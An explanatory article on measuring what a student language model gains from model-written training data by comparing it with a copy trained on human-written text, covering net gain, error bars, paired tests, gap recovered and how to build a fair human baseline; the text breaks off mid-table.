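# Human-written data as a baseline for measuring what models gain from model-written training data

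## What is being compared, and why is human-written text the yardstick?

A human-written baseline is a control condition in experiments where one language model learns from text written by another. Such training usually raises the learner's test scores, but most relevant text would raise them somewhat, so the rise alone does not show how much the other model contributed. Researchers therefore train a second copy of the same starting model on comparable human-written text and give both copies the same test. The gap between the two results is their estimate of what the model-written text added.

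The model that learns and then takes the test is the student. The model whose answers serve as training text is the teacher.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, which *FineInstructions* (Patel and Raffel, 2026) describes as a "predict the next word" objective on a vast amount of unstructured text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text but often bad at following instructions. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text after pretraining alone, and did not stop when it should have.

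A much smaller second stage corrects this. In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, the model trains on prompt-output pairs, each a question or instruction with the answer the student should learn to produce. A pair from school arithmetic might have the prompt "Three pencils cost 45 cents. How much do seven cost?" and the output "One pencil costs 15 cents, so seven cost 105 cents." Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the student predicts the outputs. In lightly simplified form, the loss that Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, give for this stage is

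$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of training pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$ and its output $y$, and $\theta$ denotes the student's parameters. The term $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the student assigns to the whole output given the prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in $D$. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the minus sign makes the loss large when the student assigns low probability to the desired outputs.

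A student produces an output token by token, so the log-probability of the whole is a sum over its $T$ tokens:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the output tokens before it. Wang and colleagues gave the prompt's own tokens a weight of zero in the loss, so their student learned to answer instructions and not to write them.

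The author of $y$ does not appear in these formulas, so an experimenter can replace a person's solution with a model's, keep the rest of the training procedure the same, and compare the two directly.

Perplexity comes from the same quantities. It measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and it is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

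Suppose an answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. Low perplexity means that the student finds the text predictable, so even a wrong answer can have very low perplexity if its phrasing is familiar.

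Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. Lambert's course lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* separates two senses of the word. In the technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for every next token. In the everyday sense, a developer trains a weaker model on text from a stronger one. The everyday sense matters more here, partly because, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out, companies that sell access to their models over the internet do not expose the information that the technical version needs. Customers get only text, which is enough for SFT.

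### Three scores for one student

In an invented example, a student model solves 40 of 100 school word problems before the training under study. One copy then trains on 5,000 problems with solutions written by a stronger model, and solves 64 of the same 100. Its gain is the score after training minus the score before, or 24 points.

Some of the 24-point gain may come from training on 5,000 worked problems, whoever wrote the solutions, rather than from the teacher. The copy may have learned to write out intermediate steps, or to put the final number where the grading program reads it, and it could have learned either from a textbook. To check this, another copy trains on 5,000 problems with solutions that people wrote, and it solves 58. Human-written text was therefore enough to produce 18 of the 24 points. The net gain is the score after training on model-written data minus the score after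 training on human-written data, which here is 6 points.

If the copy trained on human-written solutions had solved only 42, the net gain would have been 22 points, and the teacher model would look close to indispensable. If that copy had solved 66, the model-written solutions would have been worse training material despite the 24-point gain. The score of 64 is consistent with all of these cases.

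Comparing only the two trained students, without the untouched student's score, can mislead just as badly. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, to summarise Reddit posts, and had a judge model (a language model that grades or compares answers) choose between each summary and a reference summary. The untouched student won 41% of these comparisons. After training on 230 human-labelled examples, it won 20%. It needed about 6,000 examples to return to its original score, and reached 52% at 10,000. Anyone who used the 230-example student as the only baseline for a student trained on model-written data would have counted the damage done by a tiny human dataset as a benefit of the model-written one.

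### Two reasons for asking

To find out which data a developer should pay for, Banerjee and colleagues compared human and model-written data on a fixed budget instead of a fixed number of examples. They estimated that a human-annotated example costs $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid its crowdworkers, and that a model-written one costs about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or, for helpfulness, roughly 98,000 model-written ones.

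The model-written data did at least as well at every budget where they trained on both. On helpfulness, human data beat the best model-written result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three model families they tried. On summarisation, it never did. They used preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, and followed the SFT stage with a second training method that learns from the contrast. The result is therefore evidence about the whole training recipe, not SFT alone.

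A risk assessor wants to know what the teacher added to what people had already written. Interconnects quotes a claim of this type from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that competitors can use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. The claim compares what happens with the teacher to what would have happened without it, but only what happens with the teacher can be observed. The student that learned from human text is a small, testable stand-in for the case without the teacher. Assessors call the difference between what a technology makes possible and what existing means already allow its marginal risk, and a net gain is at most one part of that.

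This is also the best reason for choosing human-written text as the yardstick. If the teacher had not existed, human-written text is what would have been left to train on. It need not be the ideal training material, and in several cases in the experiments below it was not.

The two purposes call for somewhat different experiments. The price of commissioning new human answers is central for a developer but may hardly matter for a risk assessor, because the relevant textbooks and forum posts already exist and the cost is in collecting them. When budgets are equal, model-written data can show a large net gain simply because human writers are expensive. That gain would be a poor guide to what a determined developer could have achieved with existing human-written text.

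### Translation, 2016

The experiment has a clear ancestor in machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted to shrink a large English-to-German translation model, with 221 million parameters, into one of 84 million. Ideally the student would learn the teacher's probability for every possible translation of every sentence, which means minimising

$$-\sum_{u} q(u \mid s)\,\log p(u \mid s)$$

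where $s$ is the source sentence, $u$ runs over all possible translations, $q$ is the teacher's probability and $p$ the student's. Nobody can compute that sum, because the number of possible translations grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single term. They let the teacher search for one highly probable translation $\hat{u}$ and trained the student to minimise $-\log p(\hat{u} \mid s)$. This is the SFT loss for a single pair, with the teacher's translation in the place of the human one. As an approximation it looks crude, since a single output of this kind held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

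The student that learned from the teacher's translations scored 19.0 on BLEU, compared with 17.6 for the student that learned from human translations and 19.5 for the teacher itself. BLEU counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. On a much smaller Thai-to-English dataset, the advantage was 0.7 points. Both students saw the same source sentences, so only the translations differed, which makes this a cleaner comparison than many later ones. There is no score from before training, because translation models of that period started from random parameters and could not yet translate anything.

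The student trained on the teacher's text translated better but was much worse at predicting the test set's human translations. Its perplexity on them was 22.7, compared with 8.2 for the student trained on human text. Kim and Rush attributed this to the student using its limited capacity to model the teacher's most likely phrasings rather than the full variety of human ones.

*KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in translation, still credits the recipe to Kim and Rush and describes it as two steps, in which the teacher translates the training data and the student then trains on the result.

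### The instruction datasets of 2022 and 2023

Two projects at the end of 2022 applied the idea to general instructions. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand, used them as examples to prompt GPT-3 for about 52,000 instructions, and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) started from 15 human examples and had a different OpenAI model, already trained on instructions, write 64,000 more. They used this data to train T5-LM, an 11-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they trained another copy on 64,000 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a manually curated collection, changing only the data.

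Both papers report all three scores:

| Student and test | Human-written data | Untouched | After human-written | After model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, Super-Natural Instructions test (Wang and colleagues) | T0 collection | 6.8 | 37.9 | 39.9 |
| GPT-3, same test (Wang and colleagues) | Super-Natural Instructions | 6.8 | 49.5 | 39.9 |
| T5-LM, Super-Natural Instructions test (Honovich and colleagues) | Super-Natural Instructions | 24.3 | 54.0 | 51.9 |
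| T5-LM, LMentry, a test of basic language tasks (Honovich and colleagues) | Super-Natural Instructions | 20.6 | 34.6 | 42.0 |
| T5-LM, BIG-bench Hard, original wording (Honovich and colleagues) | Super-Natural Instructions | 0.0 | 10.2 | 16.0 |

The rise from 6.8 to 39.9 in the GPT-3 rows can mislead, because teacher and student were the same model and there was no stronger model to learn from. Most of the 33-point gain was also available from human data. The net gain is 2.0 points against the T0 collection, which consists of existing language tasks in instruction form. Against Super-Natural Instructions it is minus 9.6, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the similar style and format of that collection's training and test tasks. The student and the test were the same in both comparisons, so the difference between the two net gains comes from the choice of human text.

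The results are even odder because many of the model-written pairs contained errors. Wang and colleagues checked 200 of theirs and found 58% of the outputs acceptable, and Honovich and colleagues judged 56.5% of their own sample correct. This data still matched or beat hand-curated data, so the students probably learned more than correct facts. In both projects, though, the model wrote the instructions as well as the answers, so we can't tell from the scores whether the students benefited from better answers or from a more useful range of questions. Kim and Rush could separate the two because their comparison used the same source sentences.

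Model-written data also spread because it was cheaper. Honovich and colleagues estimated that a model-written example cost two cents and a human-written one fifty cents or more. In 2023 a Stanford group trained its Alpaca model on instruction data from GPT-3.5. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Self-Instruct and finds it in a range of later work.

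### Model-written data in 2026

Training on model-written data was an experiment in 2022 and is now ordinary practice in post-training (SFT and the stages after it). Lambert writes that for instruction data, "synthetic has largely won". He is more guarded about preference data, where the leading laboratories still treat human judgements as a competitive asset, and about evaluation, which still needs people to establish the right answers. By his figures, well-known open datasets grew from about 10 million tokens for Alpaca in 2023 to 500 million for Tülu 3 in 2024 and 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3 in 2025. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) puts the largest SFT datasets at hundreds of billions of tokens, about as much text as GPT-3's pretraining, and notes that the training pairs often come from other models.

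Small projects also use model-written training data. *Soro* (2026) describes a Tajik chatbot whose 40,000 instruction examples were all written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. People then audited a sample of several hundred. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on a synthetic instruction set from NVIDIA, with questions and solutions by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models.

These pipelines still use human writing. Gemini wrote the Tajik examples from passages of secondary-school textbooks and Wikipedia, so the facts in many of them presumably came from people and the question-and-answer form from the model. A baseline for such a chatbot could use human-written Tajik questions and answers, which somebody would have to commission, or the textbooks themselves. The net gain could depend on which baseline is used.

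## How is the gain turned into a number?

Write $s_0$ for the untouched student's test score, $s_H$ for the score after training on human-written data, and $s_M$ for the score after training on model-written data. Each kind of data has its own gain, $G$, and the net gain, $N$, is the difference between them:

$$G_H = s_H - s_0 \qquad G_M = s_M - s_0 \qquad N = G_M - G_H = s_M - s_H$$

The untouched score cancels out of $N$, so a researcher can compute a net gain without ever testing the untouched student.

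Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, trained small open models on the same questions with either human-written or model-written answers. On one of the tests, a set of grade-school math word problems called GSM8K, one of the models, Mistral-7B, solved 41.3% of the problems before this training, 43.4% after training on 1,000 human-written solutions, and 59.7% after training on solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4. That makes $G_H$ 2.1 percentage points, $G_M$ 18.4 and $N$ 16.3. The unit matters because the same 16.3 points are also a 38% rise in solved problems over the model trained on human-written solutions, or a 29% cut in its errors.

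### Error bars

Another set of word problems, equally good, would have produced somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool and asks how far the score would move from draw to draw. If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ questions is

$$\text{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

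and the standard error of the net gain is

$$\text{SE}(N) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(s_M)^2 + \text{SE}(s_H)^2}$$

The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Over many draws, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

Ren and colleagues tested on 1,314 GSM8K questions. The two trained students' scores have standard errors of 1.35 and 1.37 points, which combine to 1.92, so the net gain is 16.3 points, give or take 3.8. Luck in the choice of questions does not plausibly explain a difference that large. The gain from human-written solutions is 2.1 points with the same margin, so the human solutions may have taught Mistral nothing that GSM8K measures.

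The same study's results for Llama2-13B on algebra problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, are much less clear. On 752 questions, Llama scored 12.6% after training on human-written solutions and 15.0% after training on GPT-4's. The net gain is 2.4 points, give or take 3.5, so the interval (−1.1 to 5.9) includes zero. A true net gain of 5 points would also fit the data, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of solution teach equally well. At these score levels, a researcher would need about 3,200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.4 points with this method. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites earlier work in which many standard language tests were too small to detect the effects that papers claimed.

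The intervals can be too optimistic when a study makes many comparisons. With five datasets, two students and two teachers, Ren and colleagues compared human-written with model-written data twenty times, counting only tests on the subject the student was trained on. Even if there were no true differences, about one of the twenty intervals would exclude zero by chance.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, an assumption that fails when a reading test asks several questions about one passage, because a student that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he treated each passage's questions as a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to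 60% too small. If that were true of the GSM8K comparison, the margin would be 6 to 9 points instead of 3.8, and the net gain of 16.3 would still exceed it.

### When the human-written data does harm

Ren and colleagues also tested each student on subjects it had not trained on. Mistral scored 26.4% on GSM8K after training on human-written algebra solutions and 55.3% after training on GPT-4's. The net gain is 28.9 points, which is larger than the 16.3 points from training on GSM8K itself.

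But the untouched Mistral scored 41.3%. Training on GPT-4's algebra solutions raised its score by only 14.0 points, and training on the human-written ones lowered it by 14.9. Slightly more than half of the net gain is therefore damage from the human-written data. All the scores in this table are percentages on GSM8K:

| Student | Trained on | Untouched | After human-written | After GPT-4's | Gain, human-written | Gain, GPT-4's | Net gain |
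|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | +2.1 | +18.4 | +16.3 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH algebra | 41.3 | 26.4 | 55.3 | −14.9 | +14.0 | +28.9 |
| Llama2-13B | ECQA, common-sense questions | 35.0 | 13.2 | 37.9 | −21.8 | +2.9 | +24.7 |
| Llama2-13B | HumanEval, programming problems | 35.0 | 7.1 | 12.5 | −27.9 | −22.5 | +5.4 |

The two Llama rows are worse. After the common-sense training, nearly all of the 24.7-point net gain comes from the damage done by training on human-written answers. The gain from GPT-4's answers is only 2.9 points, with a margin of 3.7, so the true gain may be zero. After the programming training, both students were far worse at word problems than the model they started from, but the net gain is still positive.

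A developer without access to GPT-4 who saw Mistral drop to 26.4% after training on the human-written solutions could have kept the original model, so for that row the 14.0-point gain is the better estimate of what GPT-4 added. The drop is easy to miss because the same training raised Mistral's score on algebra, the subject of the training, from 18.5% to 20.6%. A researcher should report all three scores on every test, including tests outside the subject of training.

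### Gap recovered

A gain of 18 points means one thing if the best available model is 20 points ahead of the student and another if it is 60 points ahead. Gap recovered expresses the gain as a share of that distance. With $s_R$ for the score of a stronger reference model,

$$R = \frac{s - s_0}{s_R - s_0}$$

where $s$ is the trained student's score. In the invented example of the school word problems, the student went from 40 to 58 with human-written solutions and to 64 with model-written ones. If the teacher itself solves 90, the gap is 50 points. The human-written data recovered 0.36 of it and the model-written data 0.48.

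The measure comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who studied the reverse situation, a weak model supervising a strong one. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out, their version is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the supervisor's score, "weak-to-strong" is the strong student's score after training on the supervisor's answers, and "strong ceiling" is the same student's score after training on correct answers. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak score and the strong ceiling. Students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

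This version uses the supervisor's score as the floor, rather than the untouched student's. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that some strong students with much weaker supervisors scored lower than the same model with no training. Their formula can still give such a student a positive value, because the student may have beaten its supervisor. If the untouched student is the floor, the value is negative exactly when training lowered the score, as long as the reference model is stronger than the untouched student. A value above 1 then means that the trained student scored higher than the reference model.

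Dividing by the gap also divides the error by the gap. In one experiment in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 became a gap recovered of 0.421 ± 0.042. The gap there was about 0.21, so the error grew almost fivefold. Had the gap been 0.02, the same wobble in accuracy would have moved the result by 0.45 in either direction. Even that is too kind, because the scores at both ends of the gap are noisy too. If the three errors are independent and small compared with the gap, then approximately

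$$\text{SE}(R) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\text{SE}(s)^2 + R^2\,\text{SE}(s_R)^2 + (1-R)^2\,\text{SE}(s_0)^2}}{s_R - s_0}$$

When the gap is about as small as its measurement error, even this formula becomes unreliable, because the measured gap may have the wrong sign. Suppose the untouched student scores 60, the reference 59 and the trained student 58. The formula gives $(-2)/(-1) = 2$, so a student that got worse appears to have recovered twice the gap. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid when the floor is above the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in the measure between weak models were uninformative and used test accuracy in the main text instead.

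The measure is still used. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* uses it to compare weak-to-strong training methods. The best result two human researchers achieved in seven days recovered 0.23 of the gap, and the best from a group of Claude agents recovered 0.97. A value of 0.97 means the student nearly reached its ceiling, but readers need the underlying scores to know how high that ceiling was.

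### How many human-written examples is that worth?

A developer choosing between two sources of data may find it more useful to know how many human-written examples would have produced the same score. Let $s_H(n)$ be the student's score after $n$ human-written examples and $s_M(m)$ its score after $m$ model-written ones. The data equivalent is the number $n^*$ for which

$$s_H(n^*) = s_M(m)$$

and $n^*/m$ is the exchange rate. To find it, a researcher has to train students on several amounts of human-written data and draw a curve through their scores.

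Three results from Ren and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many human-written examples the gain is worth, though they did not set out to measure this. They had Mistral rewrite human algebra solutions in its own style and kept the 240 that still reached the right answer. Training on these gave 19.6% on the algebra test, compared with 17.4% for the human originals of the same 240 and 20.6% for all 1,000 human-written solutions. On a straight line between the two human results, 19.6% corresponds to about 760 human-written examples. If the score instead rises with the logarithm of the number of examples, which is often closer to how training behaves, it corresponds to about 640. By either estimate, each rewritten solution would be worth roughly three human ones.

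That estimate is unreliable. On 752 questions, the difference between 17.4% and 20.6% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the human curve could be flat. If it is flat, no amount of human-written data corresponds to a higher score. The 240 problems were also the ones Mistral could rewrite correctly, presumably the easier ones, while the full 1,000 include the rest.

Data equivalence can also fail in other ways. On GSM8K, 1,000 human-written solutions reached only 43.4%, so the data equivalent of the 59.7% result is probably above 1,000 and may not exist. A curve that dips can instead give two answers. The Reddit summariser of Banerjee and colleagues got worse before it recovered, so a rival with the same win rate as the untouched student would be equivalent to either no human-labelled examples or about 6,000.

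### Pairwise win rate

A summary or a letter has no single right answer to check. Researchers then show a judge, human or model, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rate over $n$ prompts is

$$W = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n}$$

Let $W$ be the share of comparisons won by the student trained on model-written data against the one trained on human-written data. A $W$ of 50% means no difference between them. With 500 prompts, a win rate of 55% and no ties, the 95% interval runs from about 50.6% to 59.4%, so the true win rate could be barely above 50%. A judge model also adds its own biases, which more prompts don't average out.

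The win rate measures how often one student is better, not by how much. A student whose answers are slightly better on every prompt has a win rate of 100%. On questions with right and wrong answers, the win rate can be calculated from the net gain as $W = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{N}{2}$, because the two students tie whenever both are right or both are wrong. Mistral's net gain of 16.3 points on GSM8K is equivalent to a win rate of 58%.

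Many studies compare each student with a fixed reference and subtract the win rates, rather than comparing the two students directly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this loses information. If the two students answer almost alike but both differ greatly from the reference, the noise in their comparisons with it can hide a small difference that a direct comparison would reveal.

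### Paired tests

The error bars above treat the two students as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answered the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard for both. A paired test uses this by taking the difference question by question. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the student trained on model-written data got right, and $c$ the number that only the human-trained student got right. Then

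$$N = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}}(N) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - N^2\right)}$$

Questions that both students got right or both got wrong add nothing to the net gain, and the more of them there are, the smaller the error.

For Llama on algebra, 15.0% and 12.6% of 752 questions are about 113 and 95 correct answers, so $b - c$ is 18. The published totals don't determine $b + c$, the number of questions on which the two students disagreed, so we can't tell from them whether the net gain of 2.4 points is statistically significant. If the students' successes were independent, they would have disagreed on about 179 questions, which gives the earlier margin of 3.5 points. If they disagreed on only 60, the margin would be 2.0 points and the gain would be significant. The threshold for significance is about 84 disagreements.

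Wang measured such correlations across many pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. For two students with similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5. Applied to Ren and colleagues' results, the rule would narrow the GSM8K margin from 3.8 to 2.7 points and the Llama margin from 3.5 to 2.5. The Llama interval would still just include zero.

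Another part of the noise comes from the student's own answers. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same student may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. According to *evalci*, the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. A researcher can reduce this noise by collecting several answers per question and averaging their scores. In Miller's worked example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, four answers per question halve the variance of a score, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

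Pairing and averaging work best together. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Wang calculates that for typical models solving about half of them, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and 8 in a paired one. In a paired test with averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. On HumanEval, Mistral's net gain from GPT-4's solutions was 4.3 points, which is too small to be significant in a paired test without averaging but might have been significant with it.

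### Training seeds

None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. A seed is the number that determines a computer's random choices, such as the order in which the student sees its examples, and two runs that differ only in their seeds produce students with different scores. Ren and colleagues report one score for each condition. Their GSM8K result is strong evidence that these two students differ, and somewhat weaker evidence that GPT-4's solutions make better students in general.

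If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the researcher trains $k$ students on each kind of data, the total error is roughly

$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}}(N) = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{test}}(N)^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{k}}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 2 points. The GSM8K margin would grow from 3.8 to 6.7 points with one run of each kind, and to about 4.5 with five runs of each. A net gain of 16.3 points would exceed either margin, but a gain of 5 points would exceed only the five-run margin. Some papers report only the spread across seeds, which leaves out the error from the choice of test questions because every run is tested on the same ones.

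An easy check is to run the comparison on a case where the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test, comparing two samples from the same model. Here, one could train two students on the same human-written data with different seeds and compute the "net gain" between them. If it is 3 points, a 3-point net gain from model-written data is very weak evidence of a real gain.

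### Reporting the best checkpoint

During training, researchers save copies of the student, called checkpoints, at intervals. If they test every checkpoint and report the highest score, that score will be too high on average because the scores are noisy. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 1 point, the highest will exceed the true value by about 1.5 points on average. This biases the net gain whenever one student had more checkpoints to choose from than the other. If researchers pick the best of ten for both students, most of the bias cancels.

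Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, instead of at the end of training, added about 5 percentage points of gap recovered on predicting people's preferences and 15 on the language tasks. The advantage on the language tasks was still 10 points over a legitimate stopping rule, which checked the students against the weak supervisor's answers on separate examples. Part of the advantage was real, because the students had begun to copy their supervisors' mistakes late in training and some earlier checkpoints were better. But identifying those checkpoints required the test answers, and Burns and colleagues say the method is not valid.

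The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint on a separate set of questions and use the test set once. Another option is to average results over several checkpoints, which makes use of the extra ones. Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks. Using a paired test at a single checkpoint, Wang found a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold. After averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference was 3.5 standard errors.

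## How is a fair human-written comparison set built?

A net gain depends as much on the human-written score as on the model-written one, and researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing the human text. For Wang and colleagues' GPT-3 student, the net gain was positive or negative depending on which of two human-written collections served as the baseline. Each result rests on a different idea of what people could have supplied, so neither is the "true" one.

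### Sources of human-written text

The cleanest comparison uses people's answers to the same prompts, as in Kim and Rush's translation experiment. Ren and colleagues could make this comparison because they chose five datasets that came with full human solutions or explanations. Most subjects have no such dataset. Where one exists, it represents people answering exactly the questions the teacher answered, which can favor the human side if nobody had asked people those questions before.

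In the comparison set, textbooks and articles represent what people had already written for other readers, but they do this better for some subjects than for others. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a new area of mathematics, which might have only a few textbooks, with linear algebra, which people have also explained in lecture notes, Stack Exchange discussions and Python code. A baseline made from one linear algebra textbook would leave out most of what people have written on the subject, and would probably make the net gain from model-written data look too large.

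Forum answers already have the question-and-answer form, but they contain mistakes, jokes and replies that make no sense outside their thread. They also cover only what confused the people who asked. Some cleaning is fair, such as keeping only the answers the asker accepted, since any developer could have done the same.

Answers commissioned from experts are often the best human-written material, but they are usually also the most expensive, so these sets tend to be small. If a model scores poorly after training on 300 expert answers, the small size of the set may explain the result better than the quality of the answers.

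### Prompts, topics and format

Human-written and model-written sets that start from the same problems can end up covering different ones. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on MATH competition problems, using either human solutions or solutions by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B. They had 7,500 human solutions but only 5,809 model-written ones with a correct final answer, and the missing problems are presumably the harder ones. With ten passes over each set, the models trained on human solutions also received about 29% more training steps, which should have helped them. The model-written solutions still gave higher scores for two of the three small models, but we can't tell how much the easier selection of problems contributed.

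For other datasets, Chandra and colleagues matched the sizes of the sets, at 594 grade-school problems and 354 programming tasks, but only 250 of the teacher's 354 correct programs were for tasks in the human set. In a stricter design, researchers keep only the problems for which every set has an answer and report how many they dropped.

The model-written set can also include human knowledge. Chandra and colleagues used the known answers to select the teacher's correct solutions. On the common-sense questions, Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4 the right choice and had it write only the explanation. Both are sensible ways to make training data, but part of the net gain attributed to the teacher then comes from answers that people supplied.

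A textbook has no prompts to match, so the researcher has to match topics instead. If 20% of the test is about regression but only 5% of the textbook's pages are, the model trained on the textbook will do badly for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text.

The human-written and model-written sets should also use the same answer format, because a grading program may look for the final answer in a fixed place. In the algebra example from Ren and colleagues, the human solution and GPT-4's both end with the line "Final Answer: 17". In the example from Chandra and colleagues, a model's rewording of a human solution ends with the "Final Answer" line that the prompt asks for, but the original doesn't. If the training sets differed in the same way, some of the benefit of rewording could come from that line alone.

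Human text also tends to need cleaning. The human algebra solution in Ren and colleagues' example is two solutions joined by "- OR -", and the one in Chandra and colleagues' example includes code for drawing a diagram.

### Examples or tokens

Ren and colleagues compared training on 1,000 human-written algebra solutions with training on 1,000 written by GPT-4. The human solutions averaged 162 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 327, so the GPT-4 set contained about twice as much text. To match the sets by tokens instead, they would have had to cut GPT-4's set to about 497 solutions or find about 2,010 human ones.

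These designs can give different net gains because they hold different things fixed. With equal numbers of examples, GPT-4's measured gain includes any benefit from writing more about each problem. With equal tokens and fewer GPT-4 solutions, the student sees GPT-4's explanations of only half the problems, so the human-written set has the advantage of variety. Equal examples are the more relevant comparison for a developer who already has the problems and wants solutions for them. To test whether any text of that length would have worked, equal tokens matter more.

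But more tokens don't always help. When GPT-4 wrote its algebra solutions in a more detailed step-by-step style, they averaged 452 tokens, and Mistral scored 23.9% instead of 30.2% after training on them. Length alone can't explain GPT-4's advantage here. A simple correction for length could also mislead, so it is safer to report the comparison both with and without one.

The token count should include only tokens that carry loss, meaning those the student learns to predict. Every token carries loss in ordinary pretraining on a textbook, but prompt tokens usually don't in SFT. If a researcher cuts a million tokens of textbook into question-answer pairs, and 200,000 of those tokens become questions, the student learns to predict only 800,000 tokens, although the text is the same.

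### Passes and learning rates

Sometimes there is no reasonable way to match the human-written set to the model-written one. Yang and colleagues started with 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, and had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about them. They then trained a model on the GPT-4 text for two passes. A model trained on the originals would need 700 passes to see as many tokens, and it would probably memorise the originals' wording and get worse at other things. Two passes over the originals would also be unfair, because that model would see only 2.6 million tokens, compared with 910 million for the other.

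Yang and colleagues instead tuned the training on the original books separately. They varied the number of passes together with the share of replay, which is ordinary pretraining text mixed in to preserve what the student had already learned. The human-written baseline is therefore the best result they could get from the books, rather than the result of a recipe designed for other data. Even so, the student did worse than without any training on the books.

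The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the student's parameters, is also worth tuning separately for human-written and model-written data. Chandra and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step) with Gemma-2-2B as the student. After training on human solutions, it scored between 14% and 17% on the MATH test, depending on the combination. When both datasets used the same settings, the net gain from the teacher's correct solutions ranged from 2 to 6 points. Some of that spread is probably noise, because the test has only 500 questions. With the best settings for each dataset, the net gain is 6 points. A researcher who tuned only for the model-written data could have reported a gain of up to 9 points by comparing the best model-written score, 23%, with the lowest human-written score, 14%.

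As with checkpoints, both sides should get the same number of tries, and the researcher should choose between settings on questions outside the test.

### The control sets

A single human-written baseline shows the size of the net gain but not its source. To find the source, researchers can train copies of the student on a series of datasets that change step by step from human text to the teacher's answers.

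| Training set | What changes from the set above | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw human text, such as textbook chapters | | People |
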